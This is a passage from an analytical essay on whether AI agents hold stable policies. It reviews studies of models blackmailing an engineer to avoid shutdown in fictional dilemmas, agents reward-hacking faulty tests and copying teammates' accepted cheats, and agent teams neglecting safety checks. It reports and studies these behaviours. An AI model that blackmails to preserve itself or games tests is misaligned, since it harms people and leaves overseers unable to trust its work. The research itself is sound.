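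What the scatter means for unity depends on what we count as the planner. If each run in the investment example is a separate planner, then several planners disagreed, but each of the 25 may have kept to one aim from beginning to end and so been unified over time. If the planner is the character that all the runs present, the scatter shows that this character has no reliable policy on what to buy.

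Averaging several attempts reduces variance but doesn't change bias. If the first agent based its investment on the average of four independent attempts, the variance would fall from 0.12 to 0.03 and the total error from 0.16 to 0.07. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is seldom practical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again.

### Can training make a policy stable?

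In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training a model on situations like those in the test improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better. It reduced misconduct on the test to about zero, even though the user, not the AI, had to decide what to do in the training conversations. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut misconduct by more than a factor of three.

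According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of this work, training on good responses reduced blackmail from 22 to 15 per cent, and training on the same responses with ethical deliberation added reduced it to 3 per cent. The summary also reports that training on about 3 million tokens of advice had as much effect as training on 85 million tokens from situations resembling the test.

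These results fit the distinction between a habit and a self-governing policy. A person who has merely learned not to mark down Martin's application may still take revenge on a colleague in a meeting. A policy of never treating revenge as a reason covers both cases, as well as others she never thought about when she adopted it. Training that includes reasons may similarly help a model extend what it learned to new cases. But Kutasov and colleagues measured conduct, and a model could behave well in new cases without any attitude towards its own motives.

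Other attempts have had mixed results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how they should behave before training them on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment with the same kind of early training. Documents about misbehaving AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once OpenAI trained the model to reason. In more realistic tests with chats and agents, it made little difference whether the documents had described good or bad AIs. Perhaps early documents affect what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour, but their effect does not last through later training on something else.

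Kutasov and colleagues found that only some methods of training a model's character have effects that carry over to new situations. Such training may therefore sometimes change a model's behavior only in situations close to the training material, and a developer who sees only a good score on the original test can't tell whether the change carries over.

### Does a policy survive company?

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could see one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Across 17 experiments, Vaid ran 20,111 agents, most of them using gpt-5.6-luna.

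Seven per cent of these agents cheated when working alone. When agents worked in teams with a shared record, 94 per cent of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats. This helped, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record still cheated.

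Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may look like permission to the agent, or may show it code that works. There is evidence that permission matters even without an example to copy. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not told this. On either explanation, the agents nearly always followed the rule when alone, but broke it more often once the instructions or the record suggested that doing so would work.

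In one experiment, Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat, presented either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied it when it came from a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when it was supposedly their own. Hedden thinks a rational person should treat her own past decisions much as she treats other people's. These agents were, if anything, slightly less inclined to follow their own supposed past conduct than a teammate's.

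Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is the clearest example in these studies of a policy that held despite exposure to cheating, though it comes from one kind of task. Vaid also mentions an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so we can't assume that every Claude model would behave as Opus 5.5 did.

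Warnings from honest agents can also reduce cheating. In teams with one cheater whose work carried no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record.

A team can also behave worse than its members would alone even when no member cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, catching at least 95 per cent of cases and keeping the average cost within $1,000 per patient. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 cost $500 each. The lowest possible average was therefore $1,445, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

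Either a single agent wrote the program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or even from how the team behaves on another task.

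Missing more cases also made the programs cheaper, so the teams made a different trade-off from the single agents and did not simply do worse. But the teams don't seem to have chosen this trade-off deliberately. Their members were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three differences, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The same differences explained much less of the gap on the news task.

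In the discursive dilemma, voting makes a group incoherent even though its members are coherent. No vote was needed here, because each programmer could complete the assigned part while nobody made sure that the whole program was safe. The siblings who painted their father's house avoided this problem because each intended for the two of them to paint the whole house, not just to paint one half.

Neither mutual review nor a group chat reliably helped the teams. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a safety lead, a programmer whose job was to make the whole program safe and who could change any part of it. The nine agents could remain separate, but one of them needed an aim that covered everyone's work.

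### What comes from the model?

Two of Vaid's experiments help to separate the effects of a model's weights, transcript and notes on cheating. After the first problem, agents received a new one with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the corresponding figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Seeing the cheat did not change the model's weights. Most of the added tendency to cheat depended on the transcript, and little passed through the notes.

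But the same transcript affects different models differently. Every model that took over from GPT-4o mini had a transcript showing its drift, and GPT-5.1 returned to the original goal while others did not. Arike and colleagues had earlier exchanged transcripts between two models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's transcript than when it continued its own, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's transcript. Most of the individual changes were not statistically significant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still drifted much less than GPT-4o mini in both cases. A model's training therefore affects how easily an agent departs from its instructions under pressure, and the amount of pressure depends on the instructions, the transcript and the other agents.

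None of these studies shows that an agent must be unified before its conduct can be stable. That would require measuring some kind of unity in a model, changing it, and checking whether the model then kept to its policies better. Zhou and Ackerman measured how coherently models ranked outcomes, and found that this did not predict how well the models worked towards those outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's ranking by training Llama-3.1-8B to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The share of open questions on which it gave its highest-ranked answer fell slightly, from 36.6 to 30 per cent, and they did not test it on long tasks.

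Claude Opus 5.5's conduct does not help answer the question either, because Vaid did not test how consistent its other choices were with one another. It may have reported the faulty test every time because it has a settled outlook on honesty, or because its training gave it only a firm rule about tests.
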